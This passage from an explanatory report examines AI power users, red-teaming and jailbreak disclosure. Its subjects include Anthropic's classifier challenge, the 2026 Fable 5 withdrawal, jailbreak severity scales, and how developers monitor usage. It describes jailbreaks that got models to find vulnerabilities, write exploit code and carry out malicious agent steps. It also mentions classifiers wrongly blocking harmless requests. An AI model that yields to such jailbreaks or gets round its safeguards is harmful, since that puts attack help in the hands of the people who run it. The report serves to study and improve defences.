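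The people who used Claude for surveillance didn't need to be early adopters. In Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026), Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, Jacob Klein, says that individual government employees or contractors can now automate surveillance work that once took teams of analysts. All the cases involved Anthropic's established Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, not its newer, more powerful ones.

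Three of Anthropic's cases come closer to the idea of an enthusiast. In one, a lone French-speaking activist targeted European political parties, media and think tanks, broke into at least 14 of 42 targets, and built a search engine that exposed the personal details of people affiliated with a political movement. In another, two undergraduates in China belonged to a group that targeted about fifty organisations. One of them had interned at a security company and was being considered for a hacking job at another. These two cases show that a few people can do a lot of damage, but the people involved were breaking into other people's systems, not exploring what an AI product could do.

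In the third case, virus researchers used a platform that evaded Anthropic's regional restrictions. Anthropic worried that their work could also help someone make a biological weapon, but did not say that they intended harm. They wanted help with their research and did not appear interested in testing Claude's limits for its own sake.

Per person, the worst criminals and state operators do far more harm than the enthusiasts in the best-known agent accidents. Grigorev's mistake shut down a course platform for about a day, while the Russian group took more than 300,000 national identity records from one North African authority. Driver assistance has had worse consequences, including the fatal crashes that NHTSA linked to misuse, but the agency's findings don't show which drivers were enthusiasts.

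### Why the threat reports can't give a share of all harm

Companies' threat reports cover people suspected of malice, so an enthusiast who accidentally wipes a database won't appear in one. Anthropic says that its cases are notable and novel, not typical. The law firm Mishcon de Reya points out that Anthropic sees only misuse of its own models, and that sophisticated attackers may avoid its monitoring by using open-weight models or other providers.

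Even a complete list of cases wouldn't show what share of the harm each group caused. According to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Cybercrime* (2025), Google's security consultancy Mandiant responded to almost four times as many financially motivated intrusions as state-backed ones in 2024. If the average state-backed intrusion did four times as much damage as the average financially motivated one, the two groups would have caused about the same harm. Mandiant's figure isn't specific to AI and covers only the intrusions it handled.

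More than one group can also contribute to the same harm. Google found state-linked hackers experimenting with OpenClaw, which hobbyists had made popular. Several groups in Anthropic's report used attack software that anyone can download. If a criminal does damage with a tool or jailbreak that an enthusiast published, both contributed, so the groups' shares of the harm could add up to more than 100%. To estimate the enthusiast's share, we would need to know how much of the damage the criminal could have done without that tool or jailbreak. Some groups built their own attack software, which suggests that criminals could sometimes have done all of the damage anyway.

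### Does skill or heavy use predict danger?

Skill was a poor guide to risk even among accounts Anthropic had banned for malicious hacking. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed 832 such accounts from March 2025 to March 2026. They scored each out of 100 by adding up points for the person's threat profile, how much the model contributed and the actual or potential impact.

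They added the points because multiplying them would give zero whenever one factor was missing. Their example is an inexperienced user who experiments with a coding agent and accidentally produces a program that can attack computers and spread by itself. This user has no malicious intent, but a developer would still want to know about the program.

Technical skill and the number of different hacking techniques a person used correlated only weakly with the rest of the score (0.28 and 0.27). In a simple linear model, either would explain less than 8% of the variation. People who used the coding agent scored no higher than those who used the chatbot. What people asked the model to do was a better sign of danger. The 54 accounts that used AI to move from one computer to another inside a victim's network scored 56.4 on average, compared with 46.8 for all accounts.

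This counts against treating skilled or adventurous users as dangerous in general, but the study included no ordinary users for comparison. Its scores also measure how concerning the activity was, not how much damage it did.

### The case against the category

Critics have good reasons to drop the category of enthusiast power user. The traits that define it are matters of degree. OpenAI's definition of a power user starts at the 95th percentile, but someone at the 94th uses the product in almost the same way. Early adoption, testing limits and public display have no natural cut-off either, so two researchers who choose different thresholds could reach opposite conclusions about the same people.

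The label may also stigmatise skilled and careful users. Suppose that 500 of 10,000 users are enthusiasts, and that 2% of enthusiasts cause serious harm, compared with 1% of everyone else. Enthusiasts are then twice as risky per person, but 490 of them cause no serious harm, and 95 of the 105 people who do are not enthusiasts. A developer that focused only on enthusiasts would treat hundreds of harmless people with suspicion and miss about 90% of those who cause serious harm.

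Most importantly, the product may explain more of the risk than the type of user does. The Delft drivers watched the road with one Tesla system and relaxed with another, so their personalities can't explain the difference. In Zhong and colleagues' reports of misused files, weaknesses in the agents' software contributed far more often than auto-approve did. Whether the victim of an accident was an enthusiast hardly matters if a safer default would have prevented it for anyone.

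Defaults don't explain everything, because some OpenClaw owners deliberately bypassed a security block that others with the same software left in place. The enthusiast category is partly meant to capture this choice to override a protection.

A category can also be useful without a clear boundary. Blood pressure varies continuously, but doctors still use thresholds to decide whom to treat. If a developer knows that some customers will run agents all night on their main computers, it can test the product under those conditions before release. It doesn't need to identify those customers or label their accounts.

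To judge individuals, a developer would need stronger evidence, showing that enthusiasts cause more harm than other people who run as many sessions with the same settings and access. Suppose two customers both let an agent change a live database without approval, and only one is an enthusiast. If their accident rates are the same, the developer should address the setting and the access, and treat both customers alike.

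## How can developers learn from people who find flaws?

Developers hear about flaws from outsiders in four main ways. Bug bounties pay for private reports at any time. In a public challenge, a developer sets a target and a deadline and lets anyone attack. In invited testing, the developer or a government body picks the testers, often before release. Some people publish what they find directly.

These channels reach different people. OpenAI chooses its outside testers from its own network of vetted applicants, some of whom work as little as five to ten hours a year, according to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*. An enthusiast without credentials is more likely to enter a challenge. The testing company Gray Swan regularly runs such contests and tests new models with the attacks contestants find. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*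 lists 19 contests and 8.5 million red-teaming conversations.

### Anthropic's 2025 challenge

In early 2025 Anthropic hoped that a new set of safety classifiers, called Constitutional Classifiers, would make it safe to release more capable models. From 3 to 10 February it used them to protect a demonstration version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and invited people to get past them. The challenge had eight levels, each with a question about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic offered $10,000 to the first participant to pass every level with separate jailbreaks, and $20,000 to the first to do so with a single universal jailbreak.

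The bug bounty company HackerOne, which helped run the challenge, counted 339 participants and more than 300,000 chat interactions, or almost 900 per person. Four teams passed all eight levels, according to HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*. One used a universal jailbreak, another used a "borderline-universal" one, and two used several jailbreaks. Anthropic paid them $55,000 in total, almost twice what it had advertised.

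Participants had spent about 3,700 hours by the time anyone passed all eight levels (The Decoder, 2025), so the prize money came to less than $15 an hour, and most people got none of it. They presumably took part for fun, status or practice, the motives that early jailbreakers described in interviews. A developer can therefore get a lot of testing from enthusiasts for little money, but it can't direct them to the problems that nobody enjoys working on.

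Anthropic also learned within a week that universal jailbreaks could get past its new defence. Its researchers described an improved system the following January in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026). In more than 1,700 hours of testing, no attack got the system to answer all eight target questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would. That record is less impressive than it sounds, because the crowd needed more hours than that for its first full pass in 2025, although hours are a poor measure of effort when testers differ so much in skill. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, notes that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, needed only six hours to find a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

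### Protection for testers

Testing a chatbot's safeguards without permission probably breaks its terms of service, so the developer can close the account of anyone who finds a flaw. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had all suspended accounts during public-interest research. Midjourney did so most often. Without warning or explanation, it repeatedly suspended an artist who had shown that its image generator plagiarised. Such suspensions can quickly cost a user hundreds of dollars in lost fees.

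Suspensions also affect people who have kept their accounts. Researchers told Longpre and colleagues that they waited to see what happened to others, picked less sensitive problems, or shared findings only with close contacts. Many tested Meta's open-weight Llama models, partly because this put no account at risk. This evidence comes from informal conversations among the authors and their colleagues. It leaves out anyone who was too worried to start, and it can't show how common these reactions were.

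Longpre and colleagues asked companies for two commitments. The first, a legal safe harbour, is a promise not to sue people who test in good faith and follow published rules. Testers would have to report flaws promptly, leave other people's data alone, and keep dangerous details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. In the United States, the promise would cover claims under an anti-hacking law and a copyright law that restricts breaking digital locks, but it couldn't protect testers from criminal charges.

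The second commitment, a technical safe harbour, is a promise not to penalise these testers' accounts. Universities or non-profits could approve testers in advance, or companies could let suspended users appeal to an independent reviewer.

One objection is that criminals would claim to be researchers. Longpre and colleagues reply that protection would depend on what people did, which an investigator can check afterwards, so someone who used a jailbreak for fraud would not qualify. This answer works well for lawsuits but less well for account suspensions, because a developer has to decide whether to cut someone off before it knows what they will do next. Approving researchers in advance would help, but it favours academics. Most hobbyists have no university to vouch for them, so a fair appeals process would probably help them more.

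Companies have adopted parts of the proposal. After reading an early draft, OpenAI extended its existing safe harbour to academic research on model safety. Meta and Anthropic had safe harbours for traditional security research, but reserved the right to decide who was acting in good faith. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (June 2024), Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre still accused AI companies of implicitly threatening to ban independent researchers who exposed safety flaws. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection.

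In January 2026, HackerOne (2026) published a standard safe harbour for AI research that any of its customers can adopt. A company that adopts it agrees to treat good-faith testing as authorised, take no legal action over it, make limited exceptions to its terms of service, and support testers if someone else sues them. The commitments cover only systems the company owns or controls. They are close to the legal half of what Longpre and colleagues proposed, but don't include a promise to keep testers' accounts open.

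CyberScoop reported at the time that the two best-known AI companies kept tighter control. Anthropic's policy required testers to do no more than necessary to prove a flaw existed, and not to disclose it to anyone else without notice from the company. In the same policy, Anthropic said it supported their right to publish and only wanted to coordinate the timing. That request is reasonable if the company replies quickly and fixes what people report.

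### One report for many developers

Some people who want to report a flaw privately don't know where to send it. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. Many researchers they spoke to had not heard of the relevant channels, including those at OpenAI and Anthropic. The reporting forms had between 7 and 53 fields. Only three of the 12 systems, including Anthropic's, accepted anonymous reports.

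A universal jailbreak may work on several companies' models, but the researchers found little evidence that developers passed reports on to competitors. The finder therefore has to fill in a separate form for each company. A hobbyist may well stop after one form, or just post the jailbreak on social media.

The researchers built a reporting system, FLARE-AI, to solve this problem. People reporting a flaw first say whether it has already caused harm, whether a malicious person could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. The system sends anyone reporting such material to the proper authorities, because even possessing the evidence can be a crime. Everyone else has to complete only six of up to 30 fields. They can then download the report or have the system send it to any of dozens of developers, security agencies and databases. FLARE-AI keeps no central copy, which gives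 attackers less to steal.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google helped develop the system, and several of the organisations involved have committed to connecting to it. However, the researchers have not yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster fixes, and it cannot force companies to act on the reports they receive.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5

In June 2026, a dispute over one report of a flaw led Anthropic to take its best models offline for almost three weeks. Professional researchers at Amazon found the flaw, not hobbyists, but the case shows how badly disclosure can go when the parties disagree about how serious a finding is.

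Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, on 9 June. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted partners in Project Glasswing, a programme for defending software against attack. Fable 5 was for the public, and Anthropic announced it as a model "that we’ve made safe for general use". Its classifiers blocked risky cybersecurity requests and passed them to an older model, Opus 4.8. Testers inside and outside the company had spent 1,000 hours on Fable 5 without finding a universal jailbreak.

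The head of AISI's red team wrote on 9 June that the team had needed only a few hours to get malicious answers to single questions, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026). After two more days, the jailbreak sometimes also got an agent to carry out several malicious steps.

On the evening of 11 June, Amazon called US officials about a report by its own researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. In one case, Fable 5 also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* reports that at least five other companies also contacted officials. Amazon's role was surprising because it is a major investor in Anthropic.

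Accounts of the next day differ. An official told Axios that the government spent hours on the morning of 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the company got a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take down both models because of a national security threat, with no further details. At about 5:30 p.m. the government imposed export controls that barred all foreign nationals from using either model, even if they lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut out everyone.

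The government worried that foreign adversaries could repeat what American researchers had done and reach the hacking abilities that had kept Mythos 5 off the open market. An official told Axios that other companies' models posed no such threat because they were less capable than Mythos. Another source accused Anthropic of a "lack of seriousness" for treating the report as an isolated case instead of fixing the flaw or pausing access.

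Anthropic tested the claim by giving the same tasks to weaker models. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tried, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smallest, could also write the one demonstration of an attack. If that is right, Amazon's researchers got past a safeguard but reached nothing that an attacker couldn't get elsewhere.

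Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and helped write the international standards for disclosing vulnerabilities, reached a similar conclusion after Anthropic sent her the Amazon paper. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she described the paper's contents as the routine work of finding, fixing and testing flaws, which defenders need from any AI model. She denied that the paper showed a bypass at all, although Fable 5 had at first refused to help. Kahn (2026) summarised her view differently, writing that she considered the jailbreak easy but thought the model's value to defenders outweighed the risk.

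Dozens of other security experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. They wrote that Mythos-class models were good at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities but "not uniquely good", according to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*. However, Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026) stated that people had bypassed the restriction on cyberattacks.

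The evidence favours Anthropic on the specific findings, but it is weaker than the number of signatures suggests. Moussouris appeared to be the only outside expert who had read the paper, and Anthropic had chosen her. Amazon's researchers used known vulnerabilities and others they had planted, so the weaker models' success on those doesn't show how much further someone could have gone with Fable 5 by using the same technique on harder targets. Anthropic's published comparison covered only Amazon's findings, not the openly malicious answers that AISI had obtained.

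Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases, but it also flagged more harmless coding requests. The government let a group of US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 became available to the public again on 1 July.

Less than two weeks later, AISI found universal jailbreaks for hacking in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol within hours, according to *Policy Pulse* (2026). This sounds more serious than Amazon's finding, but the US government was lifting its limits on access to the model at the time. The people who found these flaws and the developers could hardly have predicted either decision.

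### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Security teams already have a common way to rate ordinary software flaws, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). Anthropic's proposed equivalent for jailbreaks is explicitly modelled on it, according to Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026). Anthropic began drafting it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners, and published an early version of this Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale after Fable 5's return. It scores a jailbreak on four axes:

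| Axis | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have | Widely available tools can do the same | The output matches experts' work or greatly speeds it up |
| Breadth | How many different targets or tasks it works on | It works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets or kinds of attack |
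| Ease of weaponisation | The effort and skill needed to turn the technique into an attack | It takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | It took months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter is keeping it confidential | It is already public |

The total determines a level: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) or CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, however broad or easy it is.

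Assessors can raise the level this calculation gives but can't lower it. Anthropic gives three examples of reasons to raise it: the jailbreak has already revealed a critical flaw in widely used software, it has no quick fix, or it becomes much more dangerous in combination with another jailbreak. This rule should make it harder for a developer to downplay an embarrassing result. But the developer could still give low scores on the individual axes, since scoring them requires a lot of judgement.

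Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that was disclosed in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found the flaw that month, when no other tool could, the gain would have been large and the jailbreak serious. The same jailbreak today would provide no gain and would be rated CJS-0, because every security scanner now detects Log4Shell.

This is consistent with the rule against lowering a level, which only stops assessors from overriding the calculation. The calculation itself depends on the tools available at the time, so a jailbreak can become less serious without anyone fixing it, because other products have improved.

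By Anthropic's account, weaker models could match all of Amazon's findings, which would make them CJS-0. But working that out took tests on many models, and Anthropic reviewed the evidence with the government and Amazon for about two weeks. The CJS scale would have been much less useful on the afternoon of 12 June, when Anthropic says it didn't know what the alleged threat was.

### Who should do the scoring?

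A developer has reason to want a low severity score for a jailbreak of its model, because a high one could reduce its sales or lead the government to intervene, while its competitors may want a high one. CNAS wants two US government bodies, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the National Security Agency, to receive reports, reproduce the jailbreaks, test them on other companies' models and judge how serious they are. These bodies could use classified knowledge about attackers and warn every affected developer through one central process.

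Governments have interests too. Anthropic was suing the US government over a Pentagon blacklisting when the export controls took effect. Senator Mark Warner, who supports rules for advanced AI, asked whether the controls reflected security concerns or hostility to the company. A better arrangement might be for the developer and an independent body to score the same jailbreak separately and publish both results, with enough reasoning to show where the two disagree.

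CNAS also proposed four axes. Three resemble Anthropic's: how many requests the jailbreak works on, how dangerous the results are, and how widely people can obtain it. The fourth, depth, is whether the jailbreak works for a single answer, a long conversation or an agent carrying out a long task. Anthropic's draft has no separate axis for depth, but AISI's work on Fable 5 suggests it matters, because the team needed two extra days to get from single answers to an agent's actions.

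Anthropic's scale covers only hacking, not help with biological weapons, fraud that involves no malware, or a fake sexual image of a real woman. It also doesn't measure how many people have used a jailbreak, or how many harmless users will lose something when the developer blocks it. Moussouris argued in July that overly sensitive safeguards were already holding defenders back.

Scoring jailbreaks on discoverability could encourage people to publish them. A jailbreak that its finder keeps confidential scores zero on that axis, while the same jailbreak posted on social media gets the maximum score. This is a sensible measure of immediate danger, but if developers used the scale to decide how much to pay people or how quickly to reply, they would reward those who published before reporting. Bounties should therefore depend on what a jailbreak can do, not on how discoverable it is.

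Most recently, in November, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, proposed its own system for rating jailbreaks. It grades capability gains, scope and ease of deployment, according to Ferreira (2026) in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*. These match three of the axes in Anthropic's draft, which suggests that developers are converging on what to measure. Developers would still be rating flaws in their own products unless someone else did the scoring.

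### Pliny the Liberator and the fear of bans

The best-known jailbreaker, a pseudonymous hacker called Pliny the Liberator, usually publishes jailbreaks right away. In August 2025, OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models along with a $500,000 challenge to find new risks in them. Dataconomy (2025) reported that Pliny immediately announced a jailbreak on X instead of submitting it privately.

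Fear of a ban can't explain that choice, since the models were open-weight. Money didn't decide it either, although Pliny may have doubted that a jailbreak would count as a new risk. Unlike a private submission, a public post brings an audience and credit on the first day. Better legal protection would not be enough to persuade someone who values those things most to report privately.

Shortly after Fable 5's release, Pliny claimed to have "liberated" it too. They posted screenshots of answers on hacking, chemistry and explosives, along with what they said were the model's internal instructions. In SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, an Anthropic spokesperson denied that this was a jailbreak of the company's safety systems. Anthropic said that Pliny had coaxed the model into continuing after it refused, but had not got past the separate classifiers that guard against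 the worst uses. It also said that some of the answers did not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information that was already public.

The two sides partly disagreed about what "jailbreak" means. Pliny got a model to produce answers it had refused to give, which most people would call a jailbreak. Anthropic reserved the term for something that gives real help with a serious attack. Anthropic can better tell which model answered because it can see its own logs, but outsiders can't check this. An independent score for capability gain would have been more informative than either side's statement.

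In July, Pliny reportedly claimed to have a universal jailbreak but withheld it, so outsiders can't check the claim. Later that month, the research organisation FAR.AI published tests of four leading models in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). It failed to break the safeguards of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but broke those of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each. These results don't disprove Pliny's claim, whichever model it concerned. AISI had broken GPT-5.6 Sol's safeguards earlier in July, so a model can pass one team's tests and fail another's, though OpenAI may also have made fixes in between.

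Pliny may have held back out of concern about misuse, to keep the technique working, for fear of losing access to the models, or for some other reason, and we can't tell which from the decision alone. Unless someone privately tells the developer about the flaw, anyone else who finds it can still use it, and the developer may wrongly conclude from the silence that its safeguards are sound.

Under the threat of a ban, some testers will therefore keep quiet or tell only their friends, as researchers told Longpre and colleagues. Others may decide that an anonymous post is safer than a private report linked to their account. Either way, the developer misses an early warning. Nobody seems to have measured how often either happens, but a developer could learn a good deal by promising, for a trial period, not to close testers' accounts and counting the reports it receives.

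A promise like that would appeal mainly to people who already want to report privately. To attract those who want an audience, a developer could credit them by name or pseudonym and let them publish an account once the flaw is fixed, or on a set date if the fix is slow. Dangerous details might have to stay secret for longer. Software companies have used such arrangements for years, and the arrangements suit hobbyists who care more about recognition than a few hundred dollars.

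## What can developers see of these users, and what stays hidden?

User reports contain only what enthusiasts choose to tell a developer. The developer can also study how they use its models, but what it sees depends on whether they chat in its app, use its coding agent, connect other software to its models through the API, or run an open-weight model at home.

| Setting | Can the company link actions into sessions? | Does it know the user's experience? | Can it see settings such as auto-approve? | Can it see harm? |
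|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its own chat app | Yes | Only from the account's history | Yes, for the app's own features | Mostly only what the user mentions |
| Its own coding agent | Yes | Only from the account's history | Yes | Some damage during the session, little afterwards |
| API | Not reliably | Not directly | Only from hints in the request | Rarely |
| Open-weight model at home | No | No | No | Only if someone reports it |

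Anthropic makes Claude Code, so it can follow a session from start to finish, and its study of agent autonomy relied on this. But the study measured experience by account, so a programmer who had used OpenAI's Codex every day for a year would look like a beginner in their first week with Claude Code. Harm is hard for a company to see even in its own products. It may know that an agent deleted a folder, but not whether the user kept a copy or whether the folder belonged to someone else.

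Anthropic sees less through the API, which OpenClaw owners use when they pay for a commercial model by usage. Each request includes the conversation so far, so a model can judge what the agent seems to be doing at that moment. But Anthropic has "no reliable way" to link separate requests into sessions, so it can't be sure whether fifty requests came from one agent working all night or from fifty short tasks. Any permission prompts are in software that Anthropic didn't write.

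Developers have to guess at much of how agents are used. Anthropic had Claude assess 998,481 actions that agents took through the API. By Claude's estimates, 80% came from agents with at least one safeguard, 73% had a person involved in some way, and 0.8% were irreversible. Anthropic's checks found that Claude sometimes identified human involvement where there was none, so the 73% may be too high. But some customers may have staff who review an agent's work later, where Anthropic can't see it. The company also couldn't tell whether an agent's financial trades had gone through.

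### How Clio summarises conversations

Anthropic studies usage in bulk with a tool called Clio, since renamed Anthropic Insights. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) explain how it works in *Clio*. A model reads each conversation in a sample and answers a set question, such as what the user wanted, leaving out names and other identifying details. Software converts the answers into numbers that represent their meaning and groups similar ones. Clio discards any group with too few conversations or accounts. For each remaining group, a model writes a title and a two-sentence description, and another check removes descriptions that still contain private information. Analysts see the descriptions and the size of each group, but not the conversations.

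Clio assigned 94% of 19,476 invented conversations to the right broad category. In a privacy test on 5,000 real conversations, about 10% of the raw text contained private information, compared with 1.5% of the summaries and none of the final descriptions. A model graded these results, though it had scored 98% on examples with known answers. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) showed on a local copy of Clio that an attacker could still make such descriptions leak private information, but Anthropic considers such attacks too difficult in practice to be worth an attacker's effort.

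The minimum group size protects people with unusual problems, but it also hides unusual uses. Anthropic hasn't published the minimum, but suppose it is 50 accounts and a study samples 250,000 of 100 million conversations. If 1,000 enthusiasts each try a new trick once, the sample will contain two or three of them on average, and Clio will discard the group. About 20,000 people would have to try the trick for the sample to contain 50 on average.

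Even then, Clio might group the trick with ordinary debugging, under a label that mentions only debugging. The result also depends on what the analyst asks. Asking what task each person wanted done won't show whether they had turned off their permission prompts.

These rare uses would be the most valuable to a developer under von Hippel's lead-user theory. But 20,000 in 100 million is only 0.02%, far below the level at which Rogers considers an innovation unstoppable. Clio may therefore miss the people who invent a habit but still detect the habit while it is fairly rare.

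The minimum is likely to rise, at least in studies for outsiders. Anthropic (2026) describes a pilot in which researchers at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, each studied about 250,000 conversations through Clio. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026), privacy specialists at Imperial College London then spent two weeks trying to identify users from the results. They failed, but they worked out that one group was using a particular open-source project. Anthropic plans to raise the minimums "substantially" so that only extremely popular tools could show up this way. That would help privacy but make the tools that enthusiasts adopt first even harder to see.

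The pilot also left out API customers, and its coding sessions came only from consumers who let Anthropic use their data to improve its models. Anthropic redacted descriptions of how users got around its safeguards, so the outside researchers learned less about jailbreaking than the company could.

### When the company looks at individual accounts

Anthropic can see rare uses when it looks for misuse. For safety investigations, it runs Clio without the minimum cluster sizes or the final privacy check, and a small number of authorised staff can trace the results to accounts. These staff are looking for violations, so they have little reason to investigate a strange use that breaks no rule.

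There are exceptions. In October 2024, Anthropic released a model that could operate a computer desktop, and it ran Clio on a large sample of conversations using this feature because it knew it could not predict every risk. People who try a feature in its first weeks are its early adopters, so a run like this may give the company one of its best views of enthusiasts.

Monitoring an individual usually starts when an automated system flags a conversation as a possible violation, or when Clio finds a suspicious group of conversations. Designated staff may then read the conversations and take action against the account. Looking at conversations as a group can reveal misuse that isn't visible in any one of them. Tamkin and colleagues describe a network of accounts that asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke the rules, but together they showed that someone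 was running the accounts as a coordinated operation.

Developers share some information outside the company. Anthropic has promised to tell the US government about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse. The jailbreak severity scale it is drafting with other companies rates techniques rather than the customers who use them. Police also receive reports about individuals. Daily Herald's *Your boss, tech companies and police can read your chatbot conversations* describes a Washington Post review that found a handful of cases in which AI companies had reported disturbing content to law enforcement. The review also found a dozen instances over two years of court records citing chatbot transcripts, but many of the transcripts came from the users' own devices.

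Anthropic keeps flagged conversations for up to two years and their safety scores for up to seven, whether the account belongs to an individual or an organisation. If one evening of a hobbyist's harmless experiments is flagged, the score could stay on record while several generations of models are released.

Anthropic keeps even unflagged conversations with its most capable models. Anthropic's *Covered Models* sets a minimum retention period of 30 days for every Fable and Mythos model, including those accessed through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Automated systems check the data by default. When the rule began in June 2026, it overrode existing agreements not to keep data, according to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*. Anthropic said it would log any human access and would not use the data for training.

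Other companies' rules vary, but every provider compared in *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You* (Christakis, 2026) reserved the right to have people read conversations. Conversations that someone has reviewed can stay on file for up to three years after the user deletes them.

### Would warning signs pick out the right people?

A developer might want to identify enthusiasts who are putting themselves or others at risk. It would have to judge them by their behaviour, but the obvious signs all have innocent explanations.

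An agent that runs for hours without user input may be unsupervised, or it may be running tests in a sandbox for a careful engineer to review in the morning. Total time spent with the product is even less informative, since Claude Code users average 20 hours a week, according to Anthropic. A fixed limit on run length would also go out of date quickly. One Anthropic setting makes a model produce output 2.5 times faster, so the same unattended work could finish before it triggered a warning.

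Developers can now infer less about a user from broad permissions. Running Claude Code without most permission prompts was a deliberate choice until Anthropic made it the default on most plans in August 2026. Also bypassing the automated check that replaced those prompts is more unusual. But a researcher might do so on a spare computer with nothing valuable on it, and developers can't tell from the setting alone what the agent can reach.

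Repeated blocked requests are weak evidence that someone is looking for a jailbreak, because Anthropic deliberately set Fable 5's classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless. A security engineer could trigger them repeatedly during ordinary work. In 2024, Clio had already shown that Anthropic's classifiers were wrongly flagging security-related programming questions, requests for help with CVs, and questions about the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons monsters. Rewording a blocked request is weak evidence too, since Grosse and Ebert found that many ordinary users do it.

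False alarms are a bigger problem because dangerous users are rare. Suppose that 1,000 of a million users are dangerous, and that 90% of them show a warning sign, compared with 2% of everyone else. Flagging everyone who shows the sign would catch 900 dangerous users and 19,980 harmless ones, so about 96% of flagged users would be harmless. Requiring two signs would help less than one might hope, because safety researchers and professional hackers are likely to show both.

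Anthropic ran into this problem when it had Claude rate the risk of groups of agents' actions from 1 to 10. One of the riskiest groups, averaging 6.0, involved disguised code for stealing API keys. Anthropic expects that many of the riskiest groups were security evaluations, in which people were deliberately testing the model.

A developer can look for dangerous situations instead of dangerous people. In its own coding agent, for example, it could see a command to delete a live database and see that the user hadn't responded, but it might not know whether a backup existed.

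### What people show in public

Forums and code repositories can reveal some of what is missing from a company's own data. A single post is enough to reveal a new trick, even one that involves a competitor's product or an open-weight model on someone's home computer. Much of what researchers know about agents that misused files came from public reports like these. Repositories can also show wider trends. Anthropic cites evidence that the share of GitHub projects with active coding agents has more than doubled since late 2025.

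But posts come from people who like to share, and public collections of conversations are skewed too. When Tamkin and colleagues ran Clio on LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public dataset, they found a larger share of attempts to test models' limits than in Claude's traffic.

A company could use public posts to decide what to look for in its own data. Clio can screen each conversation with a yes-or-no question before grouping them, and Anthropic used this to find conversations about US politics before the 2024 elections. If a forum post described a risky new way to leave agents running overnight, the company could screen a large sample of conversations for it and roughly estimate how common it was. The company would not need to match the post to an account and so expose someone who had chosen to write under a pseudonym.

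### Who reads the conversations, and did users agree?

Many ChatGPT users probably don't realise that a stranger may read what they type. *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026) revealed that OpenAI was using hundreds of contractors to read real conversations and rate the chatbot's replies. Some of the prompts asked ChatGPT to keep the content to itself. The contractors don't see usernames, but they sometimes see a summary of the user's earlier activity, which may include where the user lives. OpenAI says it first runs conversations through a filter for personal information, but admits it can miss some.

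The contractors work to improve the chatbot's answers, separately from OpenAI's safety monitoring. They have instructions to escalate possible safety concerns, so they might notice a dangerous experiment. But they see whichever conversations the project gives them, so this is a haphazard way to find risky users.

Other developers also have people review users' conversations. Anthropic does this for users who have switched on the relevant setting, and removes account identifiers first, according to *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026). Google's Gemini displays a notice that people review some saved chats. In an article about Meta's contractors, Fortune (2025) called human review common industry practice.

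Critics object mainly to the lack of informed consent. OpenAI did not answer when 404 Media asked where it had told users about the reviewers, and pointed to a help page only after the story came out. Constantin argues that removing usernames doesn't resolve the consent problem in Europe. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in September 2025 that a company's duty to inform people applies when it collects their data, whether or not the eventual recipient can identify them.

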